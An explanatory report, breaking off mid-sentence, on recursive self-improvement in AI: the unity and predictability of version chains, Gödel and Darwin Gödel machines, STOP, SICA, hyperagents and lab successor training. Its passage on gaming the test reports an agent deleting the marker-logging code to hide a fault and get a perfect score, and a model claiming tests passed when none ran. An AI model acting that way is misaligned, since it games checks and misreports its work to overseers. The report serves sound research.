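# Self-Modifying AI: Is It One Continuous Process, and Can Its Outcome Be Predicted?

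## What the question asks

A self-modifying AI system is a computer program that can change its own code, the numbers inside its neural network (its weights), its stored memory, or even its goals. Programs have made small changes of this kind for decades. Since the 1960s, people have been interested in a larger possibility, that an AI system could be good enough at designing AI to produce a better one, which would then produce a still better one. Each system in the series would be a modified copy of the one before it or a replacement for it, and an observer could describe the whole series as one process with an unpredictable outcome.

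That description combines two claims, and either can be true without the other. A comet's orbit is one process, and astronomers can predict where the comet will be in fifty years. Next season's football results will come from hundreds of separate matches, and nobody can list them in advance. Both claims are also ambiguous. "One" can mean one chain of causes, one persisting thing or one actor, and "unpredictable" can refer to anything from the next line of code to the date the series ends.

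### The terms

An optimisation process tends to bring about a narrow set of outcomes from many different starting points. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, uses a car as an example. Randomly jumbling its parts would almost never produce anything that travels, so a car is extremely improbable relative to a wish to travel. The power of an optimisation process lies in producing such improbable objects. Yudkowsky counts both natural selection and human design as optimisation processes, though he admits that the label fits them only roughly, because neither has consistent preferences. The LessWrong wiki, the reference pages of a web forum on rationality and AI, defines a measure of optimisation in bits. It is the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random try would do at least as well. If that probability is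 one in a million, the result represents log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of optimisation.

The same wiki page treats optimisation as a way of looking at a process, useful for some processes and useless for others. It is useful to assume that the chess program Stockfish will make moves that lead to a win. For a ball rolling down a rough mountainside, it is better to follow the slope step by step, because the ball will stop in the first pit it can't roll out of, even if that pit is far from the bottom.

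Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, weights, memory, goals or method of making changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reserves the term for a narrower group of programs, such as viruses that rewrite their code to escape detection but otherwise behave as before.

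A version is the system between one modification and the next, and a successor is a version produced by an earlier one. In the forum thread *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, the opening post calls self-improvement "easy" when one model trains another from scratch, and "hard" when a model rebuilds its own architecture with all its memories and goals intact. A reply asks how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor, and the answer in the thread is that nothing gets lost on the hard route. The disagreement is about what carries over from one version to the next, so the word "successor" should leave that open.

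Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement raises the ability to make further improvements. Yampolskiy does not count a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it gains nothing. The program becomes faster but no better at finding improvements. Yampolskiy also excludes buying more memory, but would count engineering a faster kind of memory.

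Current usage is looser. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI as AI systems helping to train their successors, which includes cases where people still do much of the work. The Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* reports a much stricter definition from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models: a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Today's methods, from editing the code around a model to training a new model, fall at various points between these two definitions.

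### One process, one individual, one agent

This report uses one small example throughout. Version 0, an AI system that can modify itself, produces version 1. Someone then makes an exact copy of version 1 and runs it on a second machine. One of the two systems rewrites its planning code and becomes version 2a, while the other replaces much of its memory and becomes version 2b.

Whether self-modifying AI is one physical process depends on whether each state of the machines is caused by an earlier state through an unbroken series of physical events, and on whether copying interrupts that series or only adds branches to it.

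The question of whether the versions are one individual is about sameness in the strict sense. A child and the adult that child becomes are the same person in this sense, while two coins from one mint are alike but are still two coins. The branch from version 1 into 2a and 2b creates a problem. If version 1 is the same individual as both 2a and 2b, then 2a and 2b should be the same individual. But they seem to be two, because an engineer can switch one off while the other keeps running.

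An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. Several versions of an AI act as one agent if they pursue the same goals jointly, as versions 2a and 2b would if they divided a task between them. Having similar goals is not enough, because the two versions might still compete for the same computers.

The answers to these questions differ even among familiar things. A river is one continuous physical process, and most people count it as one individual although its water changes constantly, but it has no goals. A grandmother, her daughter and two granddaughters belong to a single line of biological descent but are four individuals. The granddaughters may run a business together or fight over an inheritance, so whether they act as one agent can change from year to year. A firm can keep its name, debts and contracts after every founding employee has left. The law treats it as one individual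 throughout, and it acts as one agent when it works well, but it is hard to find a single physical process in it because its staff, buildings and machines come from unconnected places.

Writers on AI sometimes answer one of these questions by assuming an answer to another. Yampolskiy notes that recursive self-improvement (RSI) may replace most of a system's source code from one generation to the next, and he asks what "self" could then refer to. He suggests avoiding the problem by reading the S in RSI as "source-code". Such a system, he writes, tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This reading drops the claim that the versions are one individual, but it assumes that their goals stay the same, and a definition cannot settle whether goals survive the rewriting.

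The line between one agent and several may also be less firm for software than for people. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) expected advanced AI systems to share thoughts, memories and skills directly, in their stored form, and suggested that the hard distinction between groups and individuals could be a peculiarity of human minds. If 2a and 2b exchanged everything they learned every second, whether they counted as one agent or two would be partly a matter of convention. Yudkowsky also argued that a system with a plan of steps A, B and C has a reason to take step A only if it expects its future self to carry out B and C, and that this expectation requires some, but not perfect, continuity between its present and future selves.

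### What there is to predict, and who predicts it

"Unpredictable" needs the same treatment. Before version 0 has made its first change, a person could try to predict at least five different things.

| Object of the prediction | In the branching example |
|---|---|
| A single action | Which file version 2a will edit next |
| A later design | What planning code version 2a will contain |
| The goals pursued | Whether version 2b still works towards what version 0 worked towards |
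| The final outcome | What the chain will have brought about when it stops |
| The pace | How many weeks separate version 0 from version 2a |

It is possible to succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can confidently predict where the car will end up, though he cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction. He would be able to predict the destination even if the friend lived in another part of town and took a completely different route. Likewise, when Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov will probably win but cannot guess his next move. Writers in this field call this combination Vingean uncertainty.

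The airport prediction depends on believing that the driver wants his passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. It depends heavily on the belief about what he wants, and in a chain of self-modifying versions, the corresponding belief about goals is the most open to doubt. A prediction of what 2b will bring about is only as good as the grounds for thinking that 2b kept the goal of version 0, or that the predictor knows what replaced it.

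According to the LessWrong wiki, calling something an optimisation process means claiming that its result is easier to predict if we suppose it has a target. Someone who calls the whole chain one optimisation process, and also says its result is completely unpredictable, comes close to self-contradiction. The two claims are consistent only if the chain has a target that nobody knows, or if "unpredictable" refers to the steps along the way.

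How much a predictor can know also depends on their access to the system. Designers have the code and choose the objective. The LessWrong wiki's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew in advance that it would try to win, although they could not have listed its moves. An outside forecaster usually has less information. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that when METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

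The remaining predictor is the earlier version itself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that an agent building a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, what its internal state will be or what it will do. Unlike a forecaster's mistake, which may not affect the chain of versions, a mistake by version 0 determines which version 1 gets built.

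### Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky

The idea of the chain goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He predicted this outcome without describing the later designs. His only comment on goals was a proviso, often left out when he is quoted, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

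The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a numbered form, which Yampolskiy summarises. If a system AI₀ can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, and the same holds at every later step, then after enough steps some AIₙ is superintelligent. The induction assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next generation. That premise fails for the program that speeds up its own code by 20%, then 3%, then not at all. In a 1966 text that Yampolskiy quotes, John von Neumann wrote that machines that build machines produce worse ones below some critical level of complexity, and that above it the process can become explosive.

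Doubt about prediction begins with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a point "where our models must be discarded", and said that science-fiction writers ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate past it. He meant a narrower limit than these phrases suggest. He was willing to predict when such intelligence would arrive, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also discussed at length what might follow, including the possible extinction of the human race, while admitting that he had only analogies to work from. Vinge did not say which of the five kinds of prediction fail, and much of the later argument has been about that question.

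Yudkowsky gave a reason why this chain should differ from earlier ones. In 2002 he defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, and contrasted two kinds of growth. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains doing the work don't change. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also improve the improver. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes the unchanging improver as a protected level, which does the optimising but is not itself optimised. Natural selection was such a level when it shaped cats, since organisms change how selection works only in rare events such as the evolution of sex. The human brain is another, because science has not yet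 rewritten it. A fully self-rewriting AI would have no protected level.

This mainly affects predictions of how fast the AI will improve. Past growth curves come from a world in which the improver did not change, so Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to extend them to an AI that rewrites itself. By 2008 he had concluded that an AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would almost certainly improve very fast. He was more guarded in the 2002 paper, where he argued that the record of human culture does not support assuming that improvement would be at least exponential in the early stages or at most exponential in the later ones. He thinks an AI too weak to improve itself significantly would achieve nothing by trying, and he concedes that his comparisons with evolution support qualitative predictions at best.

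### The question in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 these had become practical worries for AI companies, but the old ambiguities remained. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette in October that recursive self-improvement means asking an AI to create a better AI, "a child, by analogy", then asking the child to do the same. Taken literally, the analogy answers the questions about unity, because a parent and child share a line of descent but are two individuals and need not want the same things. Zittrain also pointed out that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". After a few generations, the descendants could then differ greatly from their ancestors. He thought this also showed how hard it is to start such a chain.

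He separated two sources of uncertainty that fit the branching example. "Vertical" uncertainty arises as later systems come to look different from their predecessors, as 2a may from version 0. "Horizontal" uncertainty arises when systems communicate and change one another's behaviour, as 2a and 2b might, and testing a single model before release cannot easily reveal it. He also said that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something".

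Eryk Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press on 17 November, asked what the "self" in self-improvement is. Yampolskiy had asked the same question because all of the code might change, whereas Salvaggio asked it because the improvement loop may still need people. He starts from a claim in Chen's (2026) technical survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that every improvement loop assumes an automatic signal can stand in for human judgement. Such signals exist for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but they are much poorer for deciding which problem to work on or when to abandon an approach. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering but failed to change course when their approach was plainly not working.

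He expects the output of a fully enclosed loop to collapse into noise, like the sound from a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. This prediction is nearly the opposite of Good's, and it rests on the limits of present systems, which may not last. His point about boundaries does not depend on it. If the people who write the tests and judge the results are part of the loop, then the self-improving system is a company that includes the software, and predicting version 2a also requires predicting the decisions of the company's staff.

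## How one version produces the next

In nearly every self-modifying system that researchers have built or described, one version produces the next by the same general steps. Some part of the system proposes a change, a test or a proof evaluates it, a rule keeps or discards the result, and whatever survives makes the next proposal. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, write the step as

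Sₜ₊₁ = Ψ(Sₜ, Rₜ, Cₜ)

where Sₜ is the present design, Rₜ is the feedback from testing it, Cₜ is the set of constraints that people have imposed, and Ψ is the procedure that turns these into a new design. Ordinary tuning adjusts settings within a space that people laid out beforehand. Here, the design also includes tools and working methods that the system will use to make its next change, so a good edit can improve later edits as well.

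Systems differ in what a successor copies from its parent, what it changes, what stays fixed, and who or what decides whether to keep the successor.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, described the strictest form of the loop in 2003 and named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine is a program that works on some problem while another part of the same program, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things turn out. It looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

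E[utility | switch to the new code] > E[utility | keep the present code]

E is the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Once the proof searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the searcher itself.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) quotes two further rules from Schmidhuber's 2006 text. The machine can replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from the original ones, and it can change its utility function only if the new values are provably better according to the old ones. Version 0's standards therefore govern every later version, provided that the axioms correctly describe the machine and its surroundings.

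The drawback is that a Gödel machine cannot adopt an improvement unless it can prove that the change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool looks useful, but its effect depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, so it may help in one setup and hinder in another. A proof would need axioms from which the language model's behaviour follows, and nobody has these in a usable form. A Gödel machine would therefore leave the tool out, even if brief testing would have shown that it helped. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems built on those agents dropped the requirement for a proof.

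### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the proof with a test. A run begins with a single coding agent, a Python program built around a large language model. The model chooses each action and writes the code, while the surrounding program, often called a scaffold, supplies instructions, tools and a workflow. The first agent has two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that displays or overwrites whole files. The language model is frozen, so its weights don't change during the run, and all self-modification takes place in the scaffold.

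Each round starts with the choice of a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's weight in the draw is

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the share of test tasks that agent i solved and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solved a fifth of them (0.047). Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to become the next parent. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.

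OpenAI's o1, a different language model from the one inside the agent, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, a format programmers use to request features. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent. The parent stays in the archive unchanged.

The new agent first attempts 10 coding tasks. In the runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real requests to fix software, an agent that can still edit code then attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive, it attempts another 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the agents kept the ability to edit code, and the others could not have produced successors.

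This procedure builds a tree of versions. In the branching example, versions 2a and 2b would both be in the archive with version 1, and any of the three could be the next parent. In Li and colleagues' account, people supplied the first agent, the benchmarks, the archive rules and the safety restrictions, and the AI agents supplied the successive designs.

### What the gains consist of

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. These figures come from subsets of at most 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark without the problems that human reviewers found unsolvable. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

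The modifications were ordinary engineering. Some let agents view selected lines of a file and replace one passage without rewriting the rest. Others made agents try again when a proposed fix was empty or changed only the tests, or generate several fixes and have a model choose among them. Knowing which feature an agent would add was not enough to predict its score. Li and colleagues point to two agents that both tried to make editing more precise; one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

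Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures in this comparison come from a 50-task subset, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Variant of the DGM | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

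The second row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the first agent did all the editing, scores still rose but levelled off early. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, so the improvements helped produce further improvements. Removing the archive lowered scores the most, because one bad modification then harmed every later version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and someone forecasting from scores alone would probably have dismissed those branches. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that automated judges can make a similar mistake, suppressing unusual branches if they keep favouring familiar edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same family, rates agents by a measure based on their descendants.

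The frozen model accounts for much of the performance. The original Polyglot scores came from agents running on o3-mini, a smaller model. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the unmodified agent from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than self-modification had achieved in 80 rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 33.3% against the first agent's 32.0%, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 36.8% against 35.6%. On SWE-bench, the final scaffold worked well with a model it had not evolved with. Under Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues take their transfer tests as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot results give this little support.

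### Gaming the test, and faults in the test

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep versions that score well for the wrong reason. The researchers saw this in a separate DGM run aimed at correcting a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and a made-up result as plain text instead of running the tool. Once, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them. The researchers had the scaffold insert special markers whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided the fault.

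One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The detector then found nothing, although the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a later system, AIDE², keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

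In the main coding runs, the agents never saw SWE-bench's official tests, but the o1 prompt that suggested improvements included them, so answers could have leaked into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no memorised answers. Better evidence comes from Polyglot, a benchmark that the agents had not trained on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% there, about twice the first agent's score.

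SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Faulty tests and leaked problems make the DGM's 50% a poor measure of absolute ability. They are less likely to explain the rise from 20%, since the first and last agents used the same frozen model and took the same benchmark. A long enough run could still select for whatever the faulty tests reward.

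Even a sound test may not show what kind of improvement it has detected. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more easily from solving tasks that the system could not solve before. Lu built a small program-repair system that allowed exact measurement of both. When the system used counterexamples from failed attempts, the average number of checks it needed fell from 1,094 to about 10, but it could solve exactly the same 2,187 tasks as before. By contrast, permission to edit more of the program let it solve a task that was provably impossible under the old permissions. The DGM's gains look more like better search, because its first agent could already run arbitrary shell commands and so could in principle have made any edit that its descendants made with better tools. Lu also argues that a higher test score does not by itself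 show that a successor will do better in actual use.

### How much of the improver can change

The DGM's agents could not edit the archive rules, the choice of parents, the tests or the prompt used to get suggested improvements from o1. Other projects have set different limits on what their systems can edit.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with an improver, a short program that asks a language model for better versions of whatever code it receives. The improver then receives its own code:

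Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a score that is higher when an improver produces better solutions to other tasks. STOP uses this score because a program that is good at improving other code may also be good at improving itself. The rounds can change the improver's whole search strategy, but not the score or the model's weights. Li and colleagues rate STOP as only a partial case of recursive self-design because it modifies one improver program and not the model.

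The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) uses the same program to do the work and to improve that program. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes how SICA edits its entire Python codebase, including its own prompts, to improve its cost, speed and benchmark scores. Its solve rate rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. This is close to the DGM's gain, but the two projects used different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank them. SICA always builds on the best version so far, much like the third row of the table above. In a test with that rule, the DGM reached 39.7%.

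SICA and the DGM both depend on the fact that an agent made of code gets better at editing itself as it gets better at coding. Getting better at writing poetry would not improve its self-editing in this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one editable program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The first meta agent is instructed to modify any part of the codebase, and it can rewrite this instruction too.

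The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The original DGM scored zero on both tasks. A DGM that people had adapted by hand to each task scored 0.590 on paper decisions and 0.348 on robotics. Hyperagents, using a procedure they had modified themselves, scored 0.710 and 0.372, but the difference was not statistically significant.

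The researchers tested whether the meta agents had become better improvers in general by moving them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and preventing them from changing further. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent produced a median gain of zero, while meta agents that had evolved on papers and robots produced a gain of 0.630. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620 and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agents' better way of making improvements. The tools the evolved meta agents had written for themselves included a memory for lessons from earlier rounds and a program for tracking scores.

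A good part of the gain may come from learning to fix formatting problems. The first task agent, for example, scored zero on mathematics grading because it did not put its answers in the required format. The advantage of starting with the evolved meta agent also faded. After 200 rounds with self-modification switched back on, hyperagents that began with it scored 0.640 and those that began from scratch scored 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

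Even hyperagents could not change the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents, and their language models stayed frozen. The researchers kept the outer procedure fixed partly for safety. The agent that removed the markers from its own logs illustrates the risk. A version that can edit its own test can get a high score more easily by doing that than by improving its work.

### How a laboratory makes a successor

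Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI replace the neural network itself, which all these experiments leave unchanged. Their staff choose a design for the new network, collect data and set aside computing power, which can mean many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Training usually begins with random weights and adjusts them until the network predicts text well. Further training uses example answers, ratings of the model's output and problems that a program can check. A model trained from random weights inherits nothing directly from the old model's weights, but the data, the training code and the staff's experience carry over. A company can also continue training an existing model, in which case the successor begins as a copy of it.

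Earlier models can help build a new one by writing training code, generating training examples, grading the new model's answers and running experiments. People and automated tests evaluate the results, and the company decides whether to train further, start again or release the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a DGM could rewrite its own training script and train a new language model, but they left this for future work because of the computing power it would require.

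Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is weak evidence of who decided what to build or which experiments to run.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision, a category the company labels AL4. Anthropic produced both figures itself, using its own models to make the underlying ratings. Neither figure measures how much sooner a new model arrives, which is closer to what METR has tried to assess.

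On these figures, a laboratory's version 0 may write most of the code behind version 1 and lead about a quarter of the research, while people supervise that work and lead most of the rest. The step from version 0 to version 1 is much larger than any in the DGM's archive. One DGM round might add a single editing tool, whereas a training run can produce a model with entirely new weights. The table compares what carries over at each step.

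| System | What persists | What changes | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any code that no proven rewrite has replaced; the authority of the original axioms and utility function | Potentially any part of the program | The proof searcher |
| DGM | The language model's weights, the tests, the archive rules and most of the parent's code | Tools, prompts and ways of working | Fixed tests and a fixed rule for choosing parents |
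| STOP | The language model's weights and the score for improvers | The improver's search strategy | The score on other tasks |
| SICA | The language model and the benchmarks | The agent's codebase, including its prompts | Benchmark scores, cost and speed |
| Hyperagents | The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents | The task agent and the method of making changes | Fixed tests and a mostly random choice weighted by score |
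| Laboratory model | Much of the data, code, methods and staff; sometimes the old weights as a starting point | The weights, and often the network's design and training method | The company's staff, with help from automated tests and earlier models |

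## When a chain of versions is one physical process

In a loose sense, almost any connected series of physical events counts as one process. An example is a series in which someone lights a candle, its smoke sets off an alarm, and the alarm wakes a neighbour. Versions 0, 1, 2a and 2b are also one process in this sense, because physical events in machines produced each later version from an earlier one. Calling them one process is informative only if the criterion for being one process rules out some series of events.

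In 1948, Bertrand Russell described what he called "causal lines". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, Russell counted a series of events as a causal line if we can infer something about some of the events from others without knowing anything about their surroundings. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that this includes too much. A spot of light sweeping across a wall keeps its shape, and its current position is a good guide to its position a moment later, but the lamp produces every stage of the spot, and no stage produces the next. Philosophers call such a series a pseudo process. The benchmark scores on a published chart of AI versions are also a pseudo process, because they may rise steadily from version to version, but they don't produce one another.

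### Marks and conserved quantities

Salmon's own test, from 1984, was whether a process can transmit a mark. A mark is a local change, made once, that remains at every later stage without further intervention. A red filter held against the wall turns the spot red there, but the spot is white again as soon as it moves on. Suppose an engineer adds a pointless comment to version 0's planning code. Version 1 inherits the comment, and so does the copy on the second machine. The comment disappears from 2a, which rewrites its planning code, but survives in 2b, which replaces only memory. A false entry in the memory could survive in 2a and disappear from 2b. A process passes the test if it can carry any mark, so both branches pass. Which marks survive is more informative, because it shows which parts of version 0 the later versions still contain.

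The condition about further intervention is a problem because real processes constantly interact with their surroundings, as Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, pointed out. Sound, for example, cannot travel without a medium. A computer's main memory keeps its contents only because circuits refresh them many times a second, so a strict reading of Salmon's condition would exclude every running program. But without the condition, pseudo processes pass the test again, because someone could keep the spot red by running alongside the wall with the filter.

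If version 0 copies the comment into version 1, the mark has passed from version to version. An engineer who has to retype the comment each time is the software equivalent of the runner. The mark then reaches version 1 through the engineer, so the chain passes the test only if the engineer is part of it.

Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory collapses into a counterfactual theory of causation, one about what would have happened if something had been different. This matters less for software than for most things, because researchers can often run version 0 twice, with and without the mark, and compare the successors. Language model output is usually partly random, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the mark and several without.

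Phil Dowe argued that the mark theory was circular. In his summary, which Salmon reproduces in *Causality Without Counterfactuals*, a mark is a change that an interaction introduces, and a causal interaction is one that marks both processes. Dowe replaced marks with quantities that physics conserves, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction is an intersection of such paths where the objects exchange some of that quantity. Salmon also gave up marks, but he required a process to transmit the quantity. Dowe replied in *Causality and Conserved Quantities* (1995) that possessing it is enough. Neither version counts the spot of light as a causal process, in Dowe's case because the energy belongs to the lit patches of wall and not to the spot itself.

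Versions of a program fit Dowe's theory awkwardly. Memory chips have energy and charge, but a version is a pattern in the chips. When someone copies version 1 to a second machine, signals carry energy along the cable, but the charges that store the copy come from the second machine's power supply. Under Dowe's theory, the chips, cables and power supplies contain many causal processes, but no single one of them is version 1. The versions are still causally connected, because Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* requires only a set of processes and interactions between a cause and its effect. Salmon liked to quote the logician John Venn, who wanted to replace the phrase "chain of causation" with "rope of causation" (*Causal Process Theories*). A chain of versions is a rope in this sense because it consists of many processes running side by side.

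Conserved quantities don't reliably show which strands matter. James Woodward describes a player who chalks the white ball before using it to sink the black one. Causal processes and interactions link the chalking to the black ball's fall, but the chalk does not make it fall. Similarly, heat from version 0's processor may warm the second machine without affecting anything in 2b's memory. The theory also leaves out some things that do matter. Dowe holds that omissions are not causes, so on his view a person who refrains from throwing a rock at a window does not cause it to stay whole. Nor would an engineer who decides not to stop a risky modification be a cause of the next version, even though stopping it would have ended the chain. Other philosophers, including David Lewis, count omissions as causes. How far human supervision belongs to the causal history of an AI system depends partly on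 which view is right.

### Descent

The psychologist Kurt Lewin took a different approach in 1922 with a relation he called genidentity. Two states are genidentical if one developed from the other, however little they resemble each other. *To Be Continued* (Guay and Pradeu, 2015) stresses that genidentity requires no permanent core, which makes it useful for a system that may eventually replace all its code. Version 2a could be genidentical with version 0 without sharing a line of code. If two companies independently wrote identical programs, the programs would not be genidentical. Versions 2a and 2b both developed from version 1, but neither developed from the other, so the relation holds along each branch but not between them.

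Anyone who applies this criterion has to choose what to follow. In the DGM, the scaffold changes through a continuous series of edits while the language model's weights stay frozen. When a laboratory restarts training from random numbers, the weights do not continue from the previous version, but the training code and data may continue without a break. Leibniz similarly objected to John Locke's account of identity, arguing that continuity is not enough because something must continue.

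David Hull, a philosopher of biology, applied the idea of continuity to whole species in 1978, arguing that a species is a historical individual with a beginning, an end and organisms as its parts. Roffé, in a critical note on Gustavo Caponi's book *Linajes*, explains a thesis of this kind with lions. *Panthera leo* is the proper name of one lineage, and a lion belongs to it as a part, much as a branch belongs to a tree. Membership depends on descent, not likeness. All four versions in the branching example are therefore parts of one lineage, even if 2a and 2b end up with nothing in common. This does not make the versions the same individual as one another, any more than two lions are.

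Hull also proposed that a new individual begins when something seriously disrupts the internal organisation of the old one. A caterpillar continues to exist when it becomes a butterfly, because the change is gradual enough. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, ceases to exist when it splits in two. Some relatives of jellyfish form buds that separate and live independently, while the parent continues to exist. Copying version 1 onto a second machine is most like budding, since the original keeps running undisturbed. If 2b later incorporated some of 2a's planning code, that would be more like bacteria passing genes to each other. Hull defined "internal organisation" loosely, so it is hard to say whether rewriting half of a program in one step would disrupt it.

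Whether a chain of versions counts as one process can also depend on whether we judge by ancestry or by organisation. *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice* (Montévil and Mossio, 2020) distinguishes a historical conception of identity, based on descent from a common ancestor, from a relational one, based on how an organism is organised and how it relates to its environment. If one company publishes a model's weights and another retrains the model, the new version still descends from the original, but different people, tests and machines now surround it. A family tree would not show this change, though it may greatly affect the next version.

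### Flint's optimizing system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a whole, closed physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way.

His simplest example is a computer finding the square root of 2. The program tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible by repeatedly adjusting its estimate x:

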